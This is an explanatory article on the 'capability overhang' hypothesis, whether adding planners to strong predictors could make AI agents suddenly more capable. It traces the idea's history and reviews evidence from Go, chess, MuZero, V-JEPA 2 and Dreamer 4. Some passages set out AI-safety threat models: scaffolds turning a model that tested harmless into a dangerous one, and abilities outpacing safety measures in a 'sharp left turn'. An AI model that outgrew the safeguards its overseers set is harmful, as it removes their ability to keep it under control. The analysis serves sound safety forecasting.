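# Capability overhang from world models: whether adding a planner to a strong predictor would make AI agents suddenly more capable

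## What world models, planners and capability overhangs are

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop. Its predictions can be pixels (the next frames of a video), an internal code that no person reads, or words. A planner is a procedure that compares the predicted results of possible actions and picks one according to an objective. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and carries them out. A world model can exist without a planner. In the early 2020s, AI companies built some very strong predictors, especially large language models, that started out with no goals and no way to act. Some writers on AI safety therefore began to worry about a capability overhang, meaning ability that existing components could supply once somebody adds a missing part. If the missing part is a planner, and planners are easy to add,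 agents could quickly become much more capable without anyone building a better predictor.

### From a traffic forecast to a self-driving car

A passive predictor is a world model that learns from observations alone, takes no actions and has no goal. It estimates P(what comes next | what came before). For example, a company might fit a model to years of road sensor readings to predict driving times in a city. For a trip across the river at 8:00, the model predicts 25 minutes by the bridge and 32 by the tunnel. At 8:30, it predicts 40 minutes by the bridge and 34 by the tunnel.

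Now suppose a programmer writes a route chooser that looks up the forecast time for each route and returns the fastest, which is the bridge at 8:00 and the tunnel at 8:30. This program is a small planner with one objective and two options. It adds no knowledge about traffic, but a driver who leaves at 8:30 and would have taken the bridge out of habit now gets across six minutes sooner. The six-minute difference was already in the forecasts. An overhang is a larger unused gain of this kind.

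The route chooser assumes that the driver's choice doesn't affect the forecast. That is harmless for one car, but if fifty thousand cars head for the tunnel on its advice, the 34-minute forecast is wrong, because the model learned from a city in which drivers picked their own routes. The company then needs an action-conditioned model, which takes a proposed action as input and predicts its result: P(what comes next | what came before, action).

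A self-driving car is an agent. It senses the road, steers or brakes, and senses the road again, many times a second, until the passenger has arrived. It still uses the route chooser, but most of what it has to predict is not in even the most accurate table of bridge and tunnel times, such as what the cyclist ahead will do if the car edges left. Turning the forecast into a route chooser takes an afternoon of programming, while getting from the route chooser to the car has taken the industry many years. Much of the disagreement about overhangs is about which of these two steps adding a planner to today's predictors would resemble.

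### Where the idea came from

The older idea is the hardware overhang, computing power that exists before anyone has software good enough to use it. Anders Sandberg gave an early account in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), about a talk he had given with Carl Shulman. They asked how much hardware would be available when someone first built a human-level AI. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first such AI runs near the limit of what its builders can afford, leaving little computing power for more copies. If software is the bottleneck, chips keep improving for years before researchers find the missing insight, and by then there is enough computing power to run many copies at once, or much faster ones. A late breakthrough would therefore bring a more sudden change than an early one. Sandberg feared that most societies would be unprepared for a sudden change, with little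 time to make the AIs docile and strong incentives to compromise on safety to be first.

The research group AI Impacts later wrote a standard definition. *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term for a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software arrives. Without an overhang, AI Impacts notes, the first powerful AI might be very expensive to run, and so stay rare.

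The word "overhang" has been used in several senses. In March 2023 Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Taboo “compute overhang”*, urged people to define the term or avoid it, after asking some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and getting different answers. Stein-Perlman preferred to use it to mean that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. In *Computing Overhang*, a page on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, the term refers to new algorithms that exploit existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did. All these senses involve two things that are useful only together, one of which has accumulated while the other lagged.

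*The Agency Overhang*, posted in April 2023, applied the idea of an overhang to skills instead of chips. It argued that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, outdid people at many quick mental tasks but had little ability to carry out a complex plan of many steps. It defined agency as the ability to generate and carry out such plans for a definite purpose, like running a software company or a research programme on cancer treatments. It warned that AI systems could go from lacking this ability to having it quickly, perhaps abruptly during training, perhaps over weeks or months, and that people might underestimate how quickly this could happen.

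The argument did not depend much on how the gap would close. New training data, a new architecture or a better scaffold might close it. A scaffold is ordinary code around a model that calls it repeatedly, stores results and executes its outputs (AutoGPT was a popular example at the time). Scaffolds raised two further worries. A developer who tests a model without a scaffold may find it harmless, and somebody else may then add one that makes it dangerous. A model that programs well could also write better scaffolds for itself without large amounts of computing power. But it was unclear whether a language model plus a scaffold would ever amount to general intelligence, and in 2023 such combinations were far worse than human programmers.

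In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, Larks (2024) considered the reverse case, in which a goal-seeking system gains access to a strong language model. Earlier writers on AI risk had expected goal-seeking machines to plan badly and understand little of the world at first, and so to have about as much influence for a while as a not very influential person. Larks feared that language models would remove this period, and described them as "an accelerant for when agentic-AIs do arrive". A goal-seeking system could consult a model that forecasts and plans well, which would make it effective as soon as it had a goal.

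The two posts describe different systems and give different advice on what to build first. In *The Agency Overhang*, the predictor becomes the agent after some change to its training or to the code around it. In Larks's version, the predictor can stay as it is while a separate system with goals consults it. That system has to be good enough to pose the right questions and act on the answers.

*Agency overhang as a proxy for sharp left turn*, a research proposal by Anton Zheltoukhov that had appeared by November 2024, uses "agency overhang" in a narrower sense, for the extra performance that better prompts and scaffolds could draw from an unchanged model. (A "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities spread to new areas faster than the measures meant to keep it safe.) This is close to the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model shows in a plain test and what it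 shows after a serious effort to draw out its ability. The proposal's first research question is whether its core assumption is true. It also quotes a definition from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that fits planners rather well. In that definition, an AI improves continuously at various skills while one specific skill holds it back in many domains, and then some input makes its existing abilities much more effective.

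### The industry's use of the same words

Business news uses "capability overhang" in a different sense. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a paper addressed to governments, uses it for the gap between what AI tools can do and how ordinary customers use them. OpenAI measured this gap by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces while working out an answer. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a power user (the 95th percentile) used seven times as many as the median user. The average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as many as the typical subscriber. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the term more broadly, as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the phrase kept coming up at Davos, according to Fortune (2026). In The Decoder's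 *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*, Microsoft and OpenAI both argue that users, not models, are the bottleneck.

This gap is between what a finished product can do and how customers use it. If every subscriber used ChatGPT as heavily as OpenAI's own staff do, the industry's overhang would mostly vanish, but a system without a planner would still lack one. OpenAI's paper also uses "agency" to mean people's ability and incentive to put AI to real work, rather than a property of the AI. The overhang that safety writers describe is ability latent in the system itself, which training customers would not release.

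### Four conditions

The hypothesis that a planner would make agents suddenly more capable holds only if four things are true together:

1. Prediction is well ahead of action.
2. The missing parts are cheap and quick to add.
3. The predictor's knowledge can serve to choose actions.
4. Agents have not been improving all along.

It is hard to measure how far an agent's ability to predict exceeds its ability to act. When an agent fails to book a trip, it may have wrongly predicted how the airline's website would behave, or it may have predicted correctly but lost track of the task. Counting failures does not distinguish between these causes. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) argues similarly that benchmarks for agents typically record reasoning ability, choice of tools and completion rates, and so mix up a system's intelligence with its agency.

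A capability gain that needs few extra resources can still arrive slowly. *Computing Overhang* gives the example of a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounts for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The algorithmic gain took fifteen years, an average of about one doubling each year. Spread evenly, it would have looked like steady progress. Adding a planner causes a jump only if most of the gain comes in a few steps close together.

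The traffic forecast was excellent for the bridge but lacked usable knowledge about the cyclist. A model may accurately predict whatever resembles its data and still give poor answers about an action that nobody in the data took.

The requirement that agents have not been improving all along goes back to disputes over hardware. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) imagined a human-level AI that reads extremely fast and learns a great deal from the internet in a short time. In an online reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, one participant asked why such an AI would not have read most of the internet already, while it was less intelligent and still learning to read. The same question applies to cheap hardware, because a project that could gain from more of it would already have bought more. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* similarly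 argued that a hardware overhang supposes AI researchers would be content to pass up money. Another member of the reading group tried out the reply that perhaps machines below a certain level cannot read at all, so the material would go unused until they suddenly could. But the same person saw that the overhang does not explain why that step would be sudden.

For planners, this objection is strongest when the missing parts are easy to build. If a few hundred lines of code would turn a predictor into a valuable agent, somebody has probably tried them on last year's predictor and sold the result. Anyone defending the hypothesis has to explain why nobody did, or why it failed. One possible reason is that a planner is nearly worthless below some threshold of predictive accuracy and very valuable above it. Evidence that the parts are easy to build is also some evidence that people have been adding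 them, so one cannot estimate the probability of each of the four conditions separately and multiply them.

AI systems have been getting better at long tasks. Using measurements from the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI estimated that the length of task AI can perform doubles roughly every seven months, with models going from tasks that take an expert about one minute in 2022 to tasks that take more than 30 minutes by January 2026. This is evidence against a large capability overhang that is entirely untapped, but it doesn't rule out one that is already partly used.

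### A jump and a change of slope

A sudden gain in capability, or discontinuity, is progress in one step equal to several years of progress at the earlier rate. A lasting increase in the rate of progress is a change of slope, but the two can look alike to someone who checks only occasionally.

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose the horizon is one hour and doubles every year. After the first year, a new planner might immediately multiply the horizon by eight, with yearly doubling afterwards. Or the horizon might not jump, but start doubling every four months instead.

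| Year | Old trend | Eightfold jump after year 1 | Doubling every four months after year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 | 2 hours | 2 hours, then 16 the next day | 2 hours |
| 2 | 4 hours | 32 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 | 8 hours | 64 hours | 128 hours |
| 4 | 16 hours | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |

Eightfold is three doublings, so at one doubling a year the jump delivers three years of progress in a day. The steeper slope delivers almost nothing in a day but overtakes the jump eighteen months later. How large a jump must be to count depends on the existing rate of progress. With a doubling time of seven months, an eightfold gain is only 21 months of progress, and three years' worth would take a jump of about 35-fold.

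A steeper slope and a jump require different preparation. With a steeper slope, a laboratory that tests agents every four months measures horizons of 4 hours, then 8, then 16, so it has two readings before the horizon reaches 16. After a jump, its next test shows more than 16 hours, and safeguards designed for two-hour agents have to cope with sixteen-hour ones from the first day. Nobody could predict the jump from the old trend, so any warning has to come from examining the components before somebody joins them. People can detect a steeper slope with ordinary measurements, but they then have a third of the time they were used to between doublings, and by year four they face agents with eight times the horizon that the jump would have produced.

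## How much a planner adds to a fixed predictive model

The size of any jump in capability depends on how much adding a planner improves an agent when its predictor stays the same. Board games give the most precise measurements, because researchers can test the same neural network with and without the planner.

### The planning rule

For a plan of k steps, a planner looks for the actions a₁, …, aₖ with the highest expected score under the model's predictions, which means maximising

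E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ + V(sₖ) | s₀, a₁, …, aₖ ]

Here s₀ is the present situation, r is the reward that the objective assigns to each predicted step, and V(sₖ) estimates how well things will go after the plan ends. The world model supplies only the predicted steps, so the rewards and V must come from elsewhere.

The simplest planner draws plans at random and keeps the best. Suppose a courier crosses town in three stages and can take the main road (M) or side streets (S) on each, which makes eight possible plans. The planner draws four, and the model predicts 30 minutes for MMM, 29 for SSM, 26 for MSM and 24 for SMS. The planner picks SMS, but the courier drives only the first stage before the planner runs again with new information. A lorry now blocks the main road, so for the remaining two stages the model predicts 31 minutes for MS and 19 for SS, and the courier stays on the side streets.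 Engineers call this method of planning again after each step "model predictive control".

Four random draws have only a 41% chance of including the best of eight plans. The courier's planner could draw more, but the number of draws needed grows quickly with the length of the plan. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one of ten actions is right at each step and any other ruins the plan. With 1,000 random plans, the planner has a 63% chance of finding the right three-step sequence. For ten steps the chance is about one in ten million, even if the model is perfect. Planners of this kind therefore often look only about three steps ahead and use V for the rest.

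### Tree search

Tree search concentrates on promising plans. In Monte Carlo tree search, a network gives each legal move a probability P and each position a value between −1 (lost) and +1 (won). On every visit, the program walks down the tree of possible moves. At each position it takes the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found after that move so far, N counts the visits to the position, n counts the visits to the move, and c is a constant. When the program reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the result into Q for every move on the path. A move scores well if it has led to good positions, or if the network gives it a high probability and the program has rarely tried it.

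Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the example of a move that wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply. Suppose the network gives this capture a probability of 0.8 and a quiet retreat 0.2. With Braun's c of 1.5, invented position values and a Q of zero for untried moves, the first five visits go like this:

| Visit | Score of the capture | Score of the retreat | Move explored | Value found |
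|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.30 | Capture | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Capture, then the reply | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.42 | Retreat | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Capture | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.40 | Retreat | +0.1 |

If later visits return similar values, about 83 of the first 100 go to the retreat, and the program plays it. This happens without retraining the network, which initially gave the capture a high probability but gave the position one move later a bad value. The search combined these two outputs.

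### Measurements in Go, chess and Hex

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) measured how much search improved DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. With search and five seconds per move, the program reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Without search, it played the move to which its network gave the highest probability and reached 3,055.

Under the Elo formula, a player with a lead of d points should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of games, which is about 75% for a lead of 200. For AlphaGo Zero's 2,130-point lead over its network alone, the formula gives 99.9995%, so the network would win about one game in 210,000. That is an extrapolation, since no tournament is long enough to measure such odds. Ratings among closely related programs also tend to come out too high, which Silver's team corrected for by including matches against human professionals.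 Even so, the gain from search is very large, and the network alone was already strong. It rated within 100 points of the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

The gain depends on how much the program searches. The small network in Braun's chess program was rated 1,658 without search. With search, the program reached 2,456 at 100 searches per move, 2,925 at 1,000, 3,114 at 10,000 and 3,251 at 100,000. The first 100 searches per move added about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137.

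*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far search can replace training, using about 200 networks trained to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a 9×9 board, networks trained with ten times as much computing power needed about fifteen times less search to play equally well, until the search had shrunk to a single position. At that rate, going from a single position to Jones's usual 64-position search improves play as much as increasing training about 34-fold.

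Playing strength in Hex rose smoothly, by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Neumann and Gros's *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago. But even when strength rises smoothly with compute, a developer who adds search to an already strong network can get the whole benefit of search in a day.

### These networks had already learned from search

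DeepMind used search to train AlphaGo Zero's network, so the network was never a passive predictor. During training, the program played against itself and used search to choose every move. DeepMind then adjusted the network so that its move probabilities matched the search results and its value estimates matched the eventual winner. The improved network guided the next round of searches, so the program "becomes its own teacher" (Google DeepMind, 2017). Braun and Jones used the same loop.

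Training the network on the results of search could bias the measurements in either direction. The network alone plays better than it would without that training, which makes the planner's contribution look smaller. But the training also fitted the network's probabilities and values for use in search, which could make the planner's contribution look larger than it would be with an ordinary predictor.

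One comparison suggests that this fit matters a lot. Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design to predict moves in human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did (54.3% against 49.0%). Yet when both played with search, AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day of starting from random play.

### Search added to networks that imitate people

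Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing a passive predictor in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, where they added search to networks that had learned only from human games. For chess they used three networks from the Maia project, each trained on about ten million online games between players of similar rating (about 1100, 1500 or 1900). For Go they trained a network on some 73,000 professional games. At some settings, a network using search with only 50 simulations per move won more than 90% of its games against the same network without search. A 90% score corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points.

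Search also improved the prediction of human moves. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. In chess, the benefit grew with the players' rating, which is consistent with stronger players planning more deeply. A network that copies their moves seems to pick up only part of this planning. The strongest Maia network plays hundreds of rating points below the people it imitates, except in the fastest games.

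This is good evidence that a fixed predictor can contain unused playing strength. However, both players sampled moves according to their probabilities, so the unaided network sometimes played a bad move that it had rated unlikely. Some of the gain may have come from search removing many of these moves. The planner also benefited from having the exact rules of the game and networks that had learned to estimate who would win (V) as well as which move a person would play. Every game record ends with a result, so the data already included the labels needed to train V.

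*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) took the same approach further with Allie, a program that also learned only from people and searches longer in positions where people would think longer. Allie played at grandmaster level against opponents rated 2500. But a better network now helps more than search does for predicting human moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that predicted 57.1% of moves without search, on a test where Allie predicted 55.7% without search and 55.9% with it.

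### Most of the benefit comes through training

Classical planners receive the rules of their environment, while MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learns its own model and searches in that, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examines MuZero's components to find where its search helps most. It covers eight tasks, including Atari games, box-pushing puzzles, simulated robots and Go on a small board. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

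| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To compute what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

Search after training is the only kind you can add to a finished predictor, and it contributed the last ten points. It made a large difference in only two tasks, Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator typically added about two more points.

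These figures probably understate how much search would help a passive predictor, because MuZero's network had already been trained on the results of many searches. But they suggest that much of a planner's benefit comes only when a developer trains the network on what the planner finds. That training takes time and computing power, so the gain would look more like faster progress than a sudden jump.

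A poorly matched planner can make an agent worse. When Hamrick and colleagues switched to breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the probabilities the network assigns, performance collapsed even with a perfect simulator. The likely cause was that the network's value estimates were poor for actions the agent had rarely taken, which breadth-first search does not avoid.

Chang and colleagues found a related problem in simulated robots. They added search to MR.Q, a strong agent that normally acts without it, and its average score fell from 1.46 to 0.67 on one set of tasks and from 0.84 to 0.65 on another. MR.Q's model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, an agent that search helps on most tasks. The problem came from the value network, V. A planner picks the actions with the highest predicted value, so it favours those that the network overrates. The team then trained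 ten value networks and used the lowest of their estimates. With this and a few smaller changes, the agent with search scored 1.54 on the first set of tasks and 0.81 on the second, which was still slightly below its score without search. The fix is simple to program, but it required diagnosing the problem and retraining the agent.

### Strong chess without search

If a network can learn to predict the results of planning, it may not need a planner when it plays. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They used Stockfish, a leading chess engine that relies on search, to evaluate every legal move in positions from ten million human games. The resulting 15 billion evaluations would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations and had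 it play the move with the best prediction. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast online games.

In a tournament among programs, the network was rated 2,299, against 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had produced its training data. It also had trouble finishing games because it could switch between plans when many moves looked equally winning, so the team let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. In the same tournament, 400 simulations per move raised the rating of AlphaZero (AlphaGo Zero's chess-playing successor) from 1,777 to 2,470 and that of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero from 2,292 to 2,858.

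Searchless play has improved since. A network by Monroe and colleagues reached 2,466 on roughly the same scale, about level with AlphaZero using 400 simulations. It was trained on games in which Leela searched 600 positions per move. The same network made the full Leela engine, which searches, more than 100 points stronger, so the gains from a better predictor and a planner combine. The top engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela as of April 2026, on a different scale.

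Puzzle scores are a poor guide to this kind of strength. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), one way of fine-tuning a searchless network raised its accuracy on tactical puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its rating in actual games by 258 Elo points.

These networks make the overhang hypothesis's distinction between predictor and planner less clear, because they learned to predict the results of planning done in advance. Human writing also records the results of much planning, so a predictor trained on it may already have some of the ability that a planner would add.

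### What board games have and open-ended tasks lack

The largest gains came in games with exact rules. AlphaGo Zero's search ran on a perfect simulator of Go, so a plan twenty moves deep contained no mistakes about where the stones would be. MuZero showed that a learned model can replace the simulator. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), a language model tracked the board, the legal moves and the outcome by itself during the search. But these models learned games whose rules never change. A business negotiation has no such fixed rules, and the other side may make an offer that nobody had listed as a possible move.

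Games also end in a result that a program can check, which gives the planner its objective and provides training data for V. Without a reliable score, a planner can pass over good plans. In a robot experiment in *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), picking at random among 16 candidate plans succeeded 50.2% of the time and picking by a learned score succeeded 51.6% of the time, while always picking the best candidate would have succeeded 59.4% of the time. Mathematics and programming are similar to chess in this respect, since proof checkers and software tests can supply a score for reasoning models to learn from. It is much harder to score a research strategy or a business plan before carrying it out.

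Simulation in games also takes little time. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. If a language model needed ten seconds to simulate one step of an office task, 1,600 simulations would take almost four and a half hours for every action. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. Computation may be the least serious of the obstacles, though, since Jacob and colleagues needed only 50 simulations per move to beat the unaided network nine times out of ten. Their planner also relied on the rules of chess and a record of who won, and more computing power would not replace either.

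## What a passive predictor needs before it can plan

Before a planner can use a model that has learned to continue web videos, somebody has to give the model an action input, an objective and memory that lasts across steps, and make it fast enough for the planner to compare many plans. AlphaGo Zero's planner had a list of legal moves, exact rules and a winner at the end of every game, none of which the video model provides.

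### The four missing parts

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write the model that an agent needs as

p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here o is what the agent observes, a is its action, r is the reward, and s summarizes everything in the past that matters for the future. A passive predictor has neither a nor r.

To add the action input, a developer needs data that pair observations with actions. For a robot, that is video with a synchronised log of the arm's movements. A web video of someone pouring tea has no such log, and the person's muscles do not take the same commands as a robot's motors.

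The objective is a score for predicted outcomes. It can be the distance between the predicted scene and a photograph of the desired one, or the output of a second network trained on examples of success and failure. Either way, a person has to supply the photograph or the examples.

Memory is the s in the formula. If a video model takes in only the last few seconds, a cup put in a cupboard a minute ago no longer affects its predictions, and a plan to fetch the cup can succeed only by luck.

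Speed matters because a planner runs the model many times before each action, and generating video takes far longer than evaluating a Go position.

### Observing is not intervening

Even an accurate model with an action input can mislead a planner. Suppose a hospital has 100 mild and 100 severe cases of a disease. Its doctors give a drug to 20 of the mild patients and 80 of the severe ones. Without the drug, 5% of mild patients and 50% of severe patients die, and the drug halves both rates.

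| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 0.5 | 80 | 4 |
| Severe | 80 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 20.5 | 100 | 14 |

In the records, 20.5% of treated patients died, compared with 14% of untreated ones. A planner that compared only these two numbers would withhold the drug, even though 13.75% of patients would die if the doctors treated everyone and 27.5% would die if they treated nobody.

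Statisticians write P(y | a) for how often y happens in cases where somebody chose action a, and P(y | do(a)) for how often y would happen if the planner imposed a on everyone. If z is the severity of the illness,

P(y | a) = Σ P(y | a, z) × P(z | a)

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, z) × P(z)

where the sums run over mild and severe. The death rates are the same in both formulas, but the weights differ. Among treated patients 80% are severe, which gives 0.2 × 2.5% + 0.8 × 25% = 20.5%. In the whole hospital 50% are severe, which gives 13.75%.

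The 20.5% is a correct prediction for a patient the doctors chose to treat, so a bigger model trained on more of the same records would give the same answer. To get the 13.75%, the hospital has to record severity, or assign the drug at random for a while so that the treated and untreated groups are alike.

The same thing can happen with video. Drivers brake hard when they see a collision coming, so hard braking often comes just before a crash in dashcam footage with pedal readings. If the camera missed what the driver saw, a planner using a model trained on this footage could learn to avoid the brake. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) points out that the two probabilities agree when the observations reveal the hidden factor. That is probably why the problem has been manageable for robot arms on tables, where the camera sees most of what the human operator was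 reacting to. It is harder to be confident about records of medical, commercial or political decisions, where people act on much that nobody writes down.

### V-JEPA 2: from web video to a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, turned a passive video model into a planner for robot arms. They first trained a network of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict an internal code for the hidden parts instead of their pixels. This lets the network ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

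They then froze this network and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on top of it, using less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people steered by remote control. Each frame comes with seven numbers that give the gripper's position, orientation and opening. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. The predictor learned to output the code of the next frame from the earlier frames and actions. The clips had no task descriptions or rewards, and some showed failed attempts.

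The goal is a photograph of the desired result. The planner samples random actions, keeps those whose predicted code is closest to the photograph's code, samples new actions near them, and repeats. The arm then makes one move of at most about 13 centimetres, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again.

Assran's team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that outputs actions directly. Octo had learned from over a million robot recordings, and the team trained it further on the full dataset that their 62 hours came from.

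| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These samples are small. If a robot succeeds in six trials out of ten, its true success rate could be from about 26% to 88%. The lead over Octo on most tasks is still too large and consistent to be luck.

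In one of the laboratories, the team also planned with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, after training it further on the same kind of robot data. Cosmos succeeded in 80% of attempts at reaching and 20% at grasping the box, but failed every attempt to grasp the cup or to pick up and place either object. It took four minutes to plan each action, so a pick-and-place attempt would take over an hour. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action, which *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, describes as a 15-fold advantage. V-JEPA 2 also tried ten times as many actions in that time, so it was about 150 times faster per prediction. Some of Cosmos's poor results may therefore come from trying fewer actions rather than from worse predictions.

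The planner needed a lot of human help. The training data did not specify where the camera stood relative to the robot, so the model had to infer from the picture which way "left" was, and the researchers manually tried several camera positions until one worked. For pick-and-place, the planner received three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and it pursued them on a fixed schedule of 4, 10 and 4 steps. In the comparison with Cosmos, it planned only one move ahead, so whoever took the photographs supplied the knowledge that the robot must grasp an object before carrying it.

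### Dreamer 4: planning inside the model during training

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that does its planning during training. It plays the video game Minecraft, where finding a diamond takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player has to gather wood and stone, make a series of better tools, and then dig with an iron pickaxe. Dreamer 4 learned only from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players and did not play the game before its test.

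In the first phase of training, the network learns to predict the next frames of the game from earlier frames and the player's actions. When the actions are missing, it receives a placeholder.

In the second phase, the developers add an input that names a task, such as mining iron, and train the network to output what a human player would do next and how much reward to expect. The rewards come from events already listed in the recordings.

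In the third phase, the agent practises inside the model. The network generates imaginary play, the reward output scores it, and reinforcement learning makes the better actions more likely. This training updates only the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that estimates long-run value.

Hafner and his coauthors took two precautions to separate observation from intervention. The named task can affect which actions the network chooses but cannot directly affect the frames the network predicts. They also trained the frame predictions on a random sample of play. If they had used mostly passages in which players achieved their goals, the network would have learned that attempts usually succeed.

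Dreamer 4 needed few action labels to learn what actions do. Several versions of the model trained on all the video but received the players' actions for only part of it. With 10 hours of actions, the model achieved 53% and 75% of the improvement that came from using every action label, on two measures of image accuracy. With 100 hours, it achieved 85% and 100%. In another test, the model received actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, along with unlabelled video of the game's two other worlds, which look very different. It still achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement in those worlds. A model can apparently learn what one world looks like from passive video and apply what it learned about actions in another.

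These figures measure prediction, and nobody tested how well an agent built on 100 hours of actions would play. The agent that searched for diamonds had learned from recordings that included all the actions. In 1,000 one-hour games, the full agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. The version of OpenAI's earlier agent VPT that learned only by copying usually got no further than making sticks, although it had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube play labeled with another network's guesses at the actions.

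Hafner and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. An agent that copied human players did better when its network had first learned to predict Minecraft than when it started from scratch. It also did better than an agent built on Gemma 3, a general model of images and text that had learned from far more data. The Gemma 3 agent made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Practice against an objective inside the world model then raised success rates further, most of all for the hardest items, and made the agent faster.

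The developers also gave the agent step-by-step instructions, using a fixed list of prompts that led up to getting diamonds. The model remembers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Speed is less of a problem, since the model generates 21 frames per second on a single graphics processor, about as fast as the game runs. Training, though, took between 256 and 1,024 of Google's AI chips.

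### Asking what a successful agent would do next

There is a cheaper way to get actions from a predictor, which is to ask it what a successful agent would do next. The developer starts a record with a sign that things went well, such as "White won this game", and takes actions from

P(next action | what came before, success)

If the predictor's data include people's actions and how things turned out, this approach needs no separate planner and no new training at first. It works to some extent, but two groups of researchers have shown why it fails even when the predictor is perfect.

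Ortega and colleagues give an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The training data come from an expert who always knows where the prize is and opens that box. A predictor without the expert's information correctly gives each box a 50% chance of being opened. But once it has opened a box itself, it predicts a prize with certainty, because every opened box in its data held one. It treats its own random choice as if the expert had made it. The true probability, P(prize | do(open)), is still 50%.

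The mistake of treating one's own actions as evidence gets worse over many steps. Ortega's team simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25%, with an expert who usually plays the best one. A predictor that took its own choices as evidence of which machine was best tended to repeat them and often settled on a bad machine. When the team had it treat those choices as interventions, it learned only from the payouts, explored more, and found the best machine. Language models have this problem too. After a model guesses a paper's author, the guess becomes part of its input, and the model may continue as if the name were established.

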